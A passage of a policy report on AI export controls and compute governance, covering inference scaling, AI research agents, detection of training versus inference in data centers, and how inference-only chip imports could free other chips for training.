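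Thresholds based on training compute would also become less effective. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Current methods often plateau before that point, but OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini. Ord would keep thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still need large training runs. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or test models using large inference budgets.

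Caparelli Piochi offers DeepSeek-R1 as a real case because it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The example is imperfect because RL had also changed R1's weights. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers a newer proposal for pacing AI development, with limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. This proposal has a similar gap. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, and it would not reflect extra computation at serving time either.

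### Ord's analysis: inference during training

Developers may instead use the extra inference to produce synthetic data for training. Ord is most interested in doing this repeatedly, in a loop called iterated distillation and amplification:

1. Give a model extra inference so that it performs better than usual.
2. Train a new model to perform as well without the extra inference.
3. Repeat the process with the new model.

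DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, calling its own network thousands of times to search through moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had favored. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, still a professional level, so searching during play added more than 2,000 points even after training.

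Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, but most useful work has no such clear measure of success. Ord thinks the loop might stall quickly in language models, or work only in fields such as mathematics, and notes that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with it. If it worked, a developer could improve its models much faster than pretraining allows. Outsiders might not know, because the EU's AI Act requires oversight of a model only when its developer places it on the European market.

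An inference-only rule would permit the first step of the loop but forbid the second if the new model were at the frontier. As with rollouts, a developer could do the two steps in different countries.

### The reply

Ruiloba Portilla wrote the reply to Ord as a fellow of the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. The views in the reply are the author's own. The team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit would achieve much less if developers could use inference to make up for the lost training.

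Ruiloba Portilla finds that the data weaken Ord's argument about deployment. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget, and the plateau in scores appeared in every period. However, the exchange rate is close to Ord's. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training, making up a thousandfold difference in training takes about 16,000 times as much inference, compared with 10,000 in Ord's example. Ruiloba Portilla's reply therefore depends on models reaching the plateau before extra inference closes the gap. The evidence for this is limited because many of the training figures are estimates and the tests favor subjects with checkable answers.

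Ruiloba Portilla is more worried by the argument about training. Models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make training cheapest, and smaller models generate text more cheaply. The cost of running standard tests is also falling fast. Both trends make the loop more affordable, but neither is evidence that any developer has made it work.

### How many agents a stock of chips can run

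Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate text. The calculation assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users will accept. The number of simultaneous agents is then:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip / 35

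| Tokens read and written per request | All 3.4 million chips (tokens per second) | Agents per chip | Agents on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | about 170 | 1.7 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 50 | 500,000 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | about 4 | 42,000 |

The first row resembles ordinary chat, and the others resemble coding agents with longer working histories. The same chips run about one-fortieth as many agents in the last row as in the first.

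Direct measurements roughly agree. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, one GB300 supported 57.5 agents and one H200 supported 1.4. This probably exaggerates the difference between the chips, because Nvidia submitted the GB300's software configuration, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's itself and thinks that configuration may have more room to improve.

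An export threshold that measures only arithmetic performance permits about eleven times as many agents on GB300s as on H200s. The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s, which would run about 1,060 agents at the measured rate. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The same limit therefore allows 200 GB300s, which would run 11,500 agents.

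Better models and software also let the same chips do more. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a 5-fold to 10-fold fall. Ruiloba Portilla's median for one set of tests is 73-fold, but other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold or 32,000-fold, so the rate is very uncertain.

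Some of the 13-fold fall comes from newer chips and lower profit margins, which don't increase the number of agents that existing chips can run. If these accounted for a factor of three, the 10,000 chips that run 42,000 agents with long histories could run about 180,000 equally capable ones a year later. If the whole fall applied to the existing chips, they could run about 550,000. The owner might also switch to a larger and better model, and then the number of agents might not rise at all.

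Worldwide capacity grows as buyers add chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Multiplying the 4.6-fold growth by the 13-fold fall in cost would count the gains from better chips twice.

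### AI research as an inference workload

AI companies now use many of these agents for their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for fewer hours than the staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges software developers, and the heaviest tenth each used more than $7,000. These figures measure use, and an hour of an agent's time may produce more or less than an hour of a person's.

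By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

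Agents are still better at carrying out research than at choosing what to study. At OpenAI, very little of what they write is high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models to suggest the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the test included only researchers' wrong turns, it does not show that Claude has better judgment overall. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including the two highest on Epoch's capability index, had met the standard Epoch sets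 for employees on real tasks.

The agents' effect on the speed of a whole laboratory is harder to estimate. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and better algorithms also require compute for experiments. Some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

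METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a larger effect. AP (2026) summarized it as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so AI assistance may not explain the whole change.

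### How laboratories divide their computing power

The training run that produces a released model takes a small part of a laboratory's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers with budgets of $216 million and $141 million over roughly a year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

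Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the company's total compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses, but the training figure probably includes experiments.

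A rule that banned only frontier training would leave most of a laboratory's research computation unrestricted. Even a ban on all training would allow the laboratory to run research agents.

### Research agents on exported chips

A developer could run research agents on exported chips and use their work to train a model elsewhere. The agents would produce mainly code, experimental plans and analysis, which are easy to send across a border. This would take few chips. At OpenAI's August ratio, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would use about 24,800 agent-hours per working day, or about 1,030 agents running around the clock. At 1.4 agents per chip, the laboratory would need about 740 H200s, just under the November rule's threshold. At the GB300's measured rate, 18 chips would be enough. It would need three times as many chips in either case if all the agents' work had to be done in the same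 eight hours.

Those rates are for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A Chinese laboratory could not obtain the weights of the best American models, so it would have to use its own model or an open one like V4 Pro. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A similar lag in research ability would matter because OpenAI's use of agents grew so quickly over the summer.

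The benefit also depends on how much time the laboratory spends waiting for experiments. Suppose experiments take up 80% of a project's time and agents make the remaining work four times as fast. The project then takes 0.80 + 0.20 / 4 = 0.85 of its original time, so it goes about 18% faster. Even if the agents did their work instantly, the gain would be only 25%. If experiments took up half the time, the same agents would make the project 60% faster. A developer with few training chips probably spends more time waiting, so research agents would help it less than they help a well-supplied American rival.

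OpenAI says compute may become a more important limit as other limits ease. In August 2026, new security restrictions made it harder for its researchers to work on the Astra model. Within a week, increased use of other models had offset about 85% of the drop in chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models, which suggests that the researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can learn from what other companies have already tried.

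Agents can ease the shortage by reducing the computing time each experiment needs. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Frontier developers would gain much less because they have already optimized their own training code. Still, a laboratory whose agents helped raise its training cluster from 30% to 40% of peak speed would gain the equivalent of a third more training chips through inference alone.

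People's ability to direct and check the work would also remain a limit. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Choosing which problems to study still depends largely on experienced researchers, and a laboratory that lacks skilled reviewers and researchers cannot replace them by renting more chips.

An export rule would struggle to prevent this use. An agent that improves training software generates tokens in the same way as one that repairs a shopping website, and BIS's H200 conditions on trained weights do not cover code written by a model. A buyer in China could run such agents without any American official knowing. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia would risk exposing its training code, as well as its weights, to the operator. An American company serving its own model from a partner country could monitor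 sessions and refuse customers, but it would have to distinguish frontier AI research from ordinary programming.

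## Telling inference from training inside a data center

Enforcing a rule that permits inference but forbids training requires telling which of the two a chip is doing. An inspector could measure traffic between chips, memory use and power draw, or check whether a model's weights change. All four measures distinguish pretraining from ordinary serving fairly well, but reinforcement learning and small fine-tuning runs are harder to classify.

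### What an inspector could measure

Separate copies of a model exchange a lot of data during pretraining but almost none while serving users. The chips running one copy may exchange a lot in both cases, so the inspector has to watch the links between copies. Machines that generate rollouts for RL look much like machines serving users on this measure, since they send out text and occasionally receive new weights. Fine-tuning on a single server causes no traffic between servers.

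Measuring the volume of traffic is also easier than interpreting it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a device that recorded everything on its link would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep random samples. The paper calls it an unsolved problem to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only its declared program.

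Training uses more memory than inference because it stores more for each weight. An inference server holds the weights, often at two bytes each, and its users' caches. A common training setup also holds a correction for each weight, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 30 billion weights therefore needs 60 gigabytes for inference, plus caches, and about 480 for training. But operators fill spare memory with caches, so the total in use is weak evidence of training, and seeing what the memory contains requires access to the chip or its software. A rollout machine holds the same things as an inference server. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so it needs much less memory than full training.

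Power draw follows a rhythm in pretraining because thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange corrections together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a site's power as falling by about 30% during each exchange, roughly once a second. Serving has no steady rhythm because requests constantly join and leave the batch. On a single Nvidia A100, training moved the power draw by only about 0.4%. A fine-tuning run on one chip would therefore barely show on a building's meter, while one spread over many chips would look much like pretraining. RL is less predictable. A step of the INTELLECT-3 run lasted about 25 minutes, too long to produce a one-second rhythm, though the calculations within a step may have a faster rhythm.

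Of the four measures, whether the weights change is closest to the definition of training. An inference server's weights stay the same from one hour to the next, and a chip could confirm this by computing a short fingerprint of them. A rollout machine's weights do change, but another machine calculates the changes. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so the check must also cover the added ones. A sensor outside the chip can only detect signs of the work involved in updating weights.

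### Tests of workload classification

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested whether a power sensor could tell training from inference in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of fine-tuning, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip spends that phase mostly moving data and draws power in a distinctive pattern.

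Fine-tuning therefore remains physically different from inference, at least on one chip. However, each recording contained a single workload running in a loop, and every training recording included a complete weight update. Chips in a commercial data center instead switch between customers and tasks. A machine that only generates rollouts never updates the weights, so a good classifier should label it as inference. That label would be correct but would not reveal that the machine was helping to train a model.

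*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a classifier that uses once-a-second readings from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. The 1,404 runs covered nine types of chip, on machines with up to eight chips, and some trained models with 70 billion weights. The classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% on the hardest disguised runs, which were of kinds it had not seen before. These results also assume that the operator cannot forge the counter readings, and preventing forgery would require tamper-resistant hardware.

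Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms at a large data center. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of cases without training. If that rate held at a site with 10,000 chips that only served models, checking every chip once would produce about 300 false alarms. A regulator could reduce that number by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

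*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed a method that needs no examples of training. Inspectors read an operator's code while they record the chips doing permitted work, and later flag any activity that does not match the recordings. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 running a model with 168 million weights. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with serving, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

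An alarm from this check means only that the work was undeclared, not that a model's weights changed. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the chip ran non-AI software, and it flagged a training run that discarded every update just as it flagged runs that kept them. It also needs recordings of everything the operator is allowed to do. When Kimpson left out recordings of prompt reading, the check flagged all prompt reading. With short recordings from one day, it flagged 29% of the same serving work on other days. A commercial site may serve many models, each thousands of times larger than in these tests, and replace them often, so inspectors would have to keep coming back. They would also have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with known training, since faulty recordings can make it miss training.

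Ordinary classifiers, too, can mistake prompt reading for training, because both use a chip's arithmetic heavily. Kimpson applied two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to recordings of prompt reading. One labeled all of it as training, and the other only 2.4%. Coding agents read far more text than they write, so a data center that serves them could set off many false alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues studied a whole data center, but only with simulated power data. Their detector looks for the repeating pattern that training produces in power use, even when the pattern speeds up or slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs within a five-minute window, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. Because that rate means about three false alarms a day, they also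 tested a rule that combines a full day's windows. This rule gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days and caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the compute needed for training by 93%.

The detector identifies training by its rhythm, but servers that only read prompts, or that run a large batch of evaluations, may produce a similar one. Permitted fine-tuning would also set off the detector, and the rhythm alone does not show how large a run is.

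An inspector could instead use power readings to put an upper bound on hidden computation of any kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that this bound is very loose. In the worst case on A100s, the power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. This is because the energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, none of which the meter measures. The figure fell to 5.9% assuming that inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions. But 5.9% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s could still complete a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days.

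### Signed records of what a chip ran

Better evidence would come from the chip itself. Baker and colleagues outline a system in which trusted software on each chip keeps a record of its work:

1. The operator declares whether a job is training or inference, and where the weights and data will be in memory.
2. The trusted software compares the declaration with the code and with what the chip actually does.
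3. The chip signs a record of the job with a secret key, so that nobody can alter the record without detection.
4. The inspector checks that no records are missing, for instance by comparing the chip's total running time with the time the records account for.

If the hardware is sound, a signed record can prove that a particular chip ran particular code on particular weights. A complete set of these records could show that a server's weights had not changed for a month. The records would also show a rollout machine loading new weights many times a day, which outside sensors could easily miss. They would not expose a machine generating synthetic training data, because its weights stay the same.

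The hardware is the weak point. Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust, and flaws in a chip's circuits usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. They calculated that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. These weaknesses matter most for chips sold into China, where the buyer could study the hardware indefinitely.

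### Rerunning a sample of declared inference

Sampled reruns require less of the chip. The operator logs each prompt, reply, model version and settings. The inspector picks some replies at random, reruns their prompts on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. A small sample can be enough. If 1% of the logged replies did not come from the declared model, the probability that a random sample of 300 would include at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

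The results will not always match exactly, even when the operator is honest. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times through the same software, gave 80 different replies, although the model was set to choose the most likely token each time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, small rounding differences can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply then diverges. The inspector therefore has to allow some tolerance or compare the model's internal calculations.

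Cryptographic proofs would avoid reruns, but they are still far too slow. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2. It also cautions that in some replay schemes, a match proves only that the declared model can reproduce the calculations for a text, not that it wrote the text.

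Reruns cover only the work the operator has logged. To rule out other work, the inspector also has to account for the site's total computation, which may not match the logs even when they are accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that needs 10^25 FLOP in theory but takes 1.5 × 10^25 because the chips repeat some calculations to save memory. An inspector who did not know this could not explain a third of the computation.

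Signed records and reruns don't show what happens to a reply after it leaves the data center. A rollout or an example written for another model's training data would pass both checks, because producing either one is inference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on every link between a data center and the outside world, so that inspectors can later replay it and confirm that it matches the declared work. This would make it harder to get the results of undeclared training out of the data center. But a customer could still train a model on a correctly recorded reply.

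### How ready the tools are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI chips in April 2026. These are the ratings most relevant to an inference-only rule:

| Tool | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Deployable now |
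| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative operators, near-term against deceptive ones |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI training |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Signed records from secure areas of the chip | Needs research and development |

Ansari noted then that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against disguised workloads or measured false alarms from power monitoring. The experiments published from June to November have begun to do both. Classifiers were highly accurate on ordinary runs but sometimes much less accurate on disguised ones, which supports the split rating for classification. The experiments do not show that the methods work in a full-sized commercial data center.

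Ansari warns in the same taxonomy that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. One reason is that classifiers work only while the two activities leave different physical traces, though so far the traces do seem to differ. The other reason, that developers can increasingly improve capabilities through fine-tuning and heavier use of inference, is more serious for an inference-only rule. Generating rollouts and synthetic data to train a frontier model is itself inference, so the rule would allow it even if the classifier were perfect.

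In *Beyond Training*, published in September, Ansari (2026) examined 20 tools for governing models in use and found that 15 rest on technology a major provider already runs commercially. This rating reflects whether the technology exists, not whether it can withstand a determined opponent. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate when a highly capable state runs the model. An American inspector might face that situation with chips sold into China, especially if the buyer had the government's help.

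### An operator that controls the jobs

A trusted operator can replace much of this technology, though how much depends on what it sells. A cloud company that rents out whole machines lets the customer choose the software, so it still has to infer from power use and network traffic whether a job is training. If the company runs the model itself and sells only the answers, customers cannot load their own code or change the weights. They can train on those chips only if the operator offers fine-tuning as a service, and the operator can then record and limit each job.

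Under this arrangement, regulators have to check the operator rather than the customer. They can audit the operator's records, inspect the site and interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Inspectors could also read the operator's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this kind of access as a substitute for technology that is not yet mature, though it exposes commercial secrets.

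The operator would still not know how customers used the answers. Identity checks are also harder to apply to inference than to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that training checks typically cover large, identifiable customers running long jobs, whereas inference checks would have to cover huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software.

A data center in Malaysia could work this way if its operator ran the models and refused to rent out whole machines, and if Chinese developers were willing to hand over their weights. An American company serving its own model in a partner country would already control the jobs. For chips sold into China, the operator would normally be the buyer or another Chinese company, so American regulators would have no operator they could trust.

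## How inference chips free other chips for training

Even if inspectors could confirm that every exported chip was used only to run finished models, the buyer could still train more than before. A company that had been answering users' questions on its own chips could move that work to the imported ones and train on the chips this freed. The company would be complying with the rule, and monitoring the imported chips would not detect the training, because it would happen on hardware the rule does not cover.

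### A model of substitution

Let D be the number of unrestricted chips a buyer has, including domestic chips, smuggled ones and any it bought before the controls. Let I be the number of chips it needs to serve its users, and X the number of inference-only imports, all counted in chips of equal serving capacity. The buyer serves as many users as it can on the imports and covers the rest with unrestricted chips. The number left for training is then:

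T = D − max(0, I − X)

Suppose a buyer has 100 chips of its own (D = 100) and needs 60 chips for inference (I = 60). Without imports, it trains on 40 chips. Each imported inference chip frees one of its own for training, so with 60 imports it trains on all 100. Further imports free no more chips, because no inference work is left to move.

This version assumes that every import takes over existing work and that the freed chips train as well as the others. To relax both assumptions, let s be the share of imports that replaces existing serving, and q the training performance of a freed chip relative to the chips already training:

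T = (D − I) + q × min(I, s × X)

The table gives the training capacity with 60 imports, compared with 40 without any.

| | Freed chips train equally well | Freed chips train half as well |
|---|---|---|
| All imports replace existing serving | 100 | 70 |
| Half of the imports meet new demand | 70 | 55 |

An H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100 under a limit measured in TPP, but as much more under one based on serving capacity. In the earlier example, one H20 generated as many tokens as 0.6 to 1.8 H100s, depending on the size of each conversation's cache. It could free about that many H100s from generating replies, though fewer from processing long prompts.

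If the rule also permits rollouts, imported chips can still add to training capacity after they have taken over all the serving. Suppose rollouts make up 36% of the work of training, the share calculated earlier for a run that spends half its chip time on reinforcement learning. The 100 unrestricted chips would then do only the other 64%, and could support as much training as 156 chips working alone. Running the rollouts would take another 56 imported chips.

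### Unmet demand for AI services

The number of chips the imports free depends first on whether users are waiting for service, as many in China probably are. In *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, Lim (2024) attributed the rationing to a chip shortage. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* later described "stubborn compute bottlenecks in inference scaling and deployment", even after DeepSeek's success.

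More recent evidence is less direct. Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% year on year, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the July-to-September quarter. Jacob Cooke, a consultant in Beijing, told Chan that Chinese businesses still had a lot of "untapped demand".

Some imported inference chips would serve customers whom Chinese companies now turn away or serve slowly, so they would free no chips for training. Nobody has published a good estimate of that share, which depends partly on companies' business decisions. A company that already limits its services to save chips for training presumably values an extra chip about equally for either use, so it might well split new chips between the two. Beijing could also push companies to put training first.

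Growth in demand does not always weaken the substitution argument, however. If serving demand rose from 60 chips to 80 and the company met it with its own chips, training capacity would fall from 40 to 20. Importing 20 chips to serve the new customers would keep training capacity at 40, which is 20 more than without the imports. The effect is smaller only if the imports serve demand that the company would otherwise have left unmet.

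Serving new customers also brings in money. Alibaba's capital spending reached 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, up 60% from a year earlier, and further growth in its cloud business would help pay for more Chinese chips.

### Which chips Chinese companies would free

The effect on training also depends on how well the freed chips can train models. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, said that most Chinese developers preferred Nvidia chips for training but were increasingly serving users on Chinese-made ones. Importing chips to serve users would therefore tend to free Chinese-made chips.

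*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) puts two Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at about 55 to 75% below the H100 in performance. That gap alone does not lower q, because if the chips are also slow at serving, it takes more of them to do the same work. If a Chinese chip has a third of an H100's speed in both serving and training, an import that serves as well as an H100 frees three Chinese chips, which together train as well as one H100.

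If a chip is worse at training than at serving, q is lower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that the H200 is generally thought to keep an advantage over Chinese chips in mature software and in networking across large clusters. Both matter more for training than for serving, which fits the preference for Nvidia chips in training. The gap may narrow, since Huawei has stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters and the two companies are adapting Huawei's chips for training.

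China also has Nvidia chips at home. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found in 2025 that most were H800s and H20s. A freed H800 would train well because it does arithmetic nearly as fast as an H100. A freed H20 generates text about as fast as an H100, but it would train poorly because it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. In the model, freeing 60 chips with q at 0.15 raises training capacity only from 40 to 49.

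Smuggled chips are a more serious concern. Leicht describes the possibility that Chinese companies have to use smuggled training chips for serving, in which case imported H20s would free those chips for training. No license condition covers the smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues support their estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts partly with trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them. The category includes ordinary servers, but those that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

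If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts can power about a million chips. Imports that took over serving from a tenth of them would free about 100,000 chips. That is about four times the 24,000 linked chips needed to calculate the updates in the 10^26 FLOP reinforcement learning run considered earlier, although the freed chips might be scattered among many owners.

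The evidence on unmet demand and Chinese chips best fits the table's most cautious case, in which 60 imported chips raise training capacity from 40 to about 55. Even in that case, training capacity grows by more than a third, although the imported chips only run inference. The table's higher figures are more realistic for a company that serves users on smuggled or older Nvidia training chips.

### Training abroad and serving at home

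Many of the chips that Chinese companies train on are outside China. Sources told the Irish Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, usually leased from non-Chinese owners. According to TechSpot, one large supplier, Megaspeed International, filled data centers across the region with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. A company can train a model in these data centers, then copy the weights to China and serve it there. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the data center company GDS Holdings, told Asia Times that American controls restrict chip shipments but do not stop data or trained models from crossing borders.

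There are exceptions. DeepSeek was training in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. Chinese companies also used the Southeast Asian sites to serve foreign customers. They cannot legally move private data out of China, so a developer that customizes a model with a Chinese client's records has to do that training there.

Offshore training increased steadily after Washington restricted H20 sales in April 2025, according to the same sources. This fits the substitution argument, because companies that could no longer buy H20s for inference would have had to use more of their other chips for it and train offshore. Another possible explanation is that some companies had been training on H20s.

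Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress that rented chips abroad provide 23% of China's computing power in 2026, and could provide 32% by 2027. About two thirds of the overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia. Applying the 2026 estimate to the model puts 23 of the 100 unrestricted chips abroad and 77 at home. Suppose that all the rented chips are used for training, while 60 of the home chips are used for serving and 17 for training. The division at home is only an assumption, but it shows how differently two restrictions on rental would work.

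| Rented chips abroad | Training capacity |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 40 |
| Limited to serving, freed home chips train equally well | 40 |
| Limited to serving, freed home chips train half as well | about 29 |
| Cut off completely | 17 |

If the chips freed at home train as well as the rented ones, limiting the rented chips to inference achieves nothing, because the company can move 23 chips' worth of serving abroad and do the same amount of training at home instead. The restriction works only to the extent that the home chips train poorly or the serving cannot move. Rules on private data would probably keep some services for Chinese customers in China, but services for foreign users could move easily.

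The November 2026 rule comes closer to the last row, because its threshold applies to serving as well as training. Garcia Herrero expects China to lose mainly training capacity. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI rents its training capacity and prefers overseas providers. According to sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Moonshot would not expect such a long delay if it could easily move its training to China. A similar delay at Z.AI is weaker evidence, because American companies' defenses against distillation also contributed to it.

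According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies may respond by reversing the old division, training in China and serving from abroad. They could do some of this without a license by spreading their serving across unconnected data centers that each stay below the threshold. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

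Selling inference-only chips into China would also undo part of the November rule by returning some of the training capacity that restricting rental removes. After a complete cutoff of rented chips, 23 imported chips would restore training capacity from 17 to 40 if they all took over existing inference work and the freed chips trained equally well. Under the most cautious assumptions in the first table, restoring it would take 92 chips. This is hypothetical for now because Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China.

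### Limiting all chips

Some supporters of export controls conclude that the United States should limit China's total computing power, whatever the chips are used for, a position Leicht calls the "total compute" view. Under such a limit, inspectors would not have to distinguish training from inference, and a buyer would gain nothing by moving work between chips. Phillips-Robins and Tan's measure of the American lead, which counts every chip, is consistent with this view.

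Leicht replies that such a cap could not plausibly be called a narrow security measure, because the American government has said repeatedly that AI will drive future growth. If that is right, computing power is a basic input to the Chinese economy, and capping it would limit China's growth. Leicht accepts that the policy might be right, particularly if widespread use of AI will matter more than having the best model, but thinks its supporters understate how big a change it would be.

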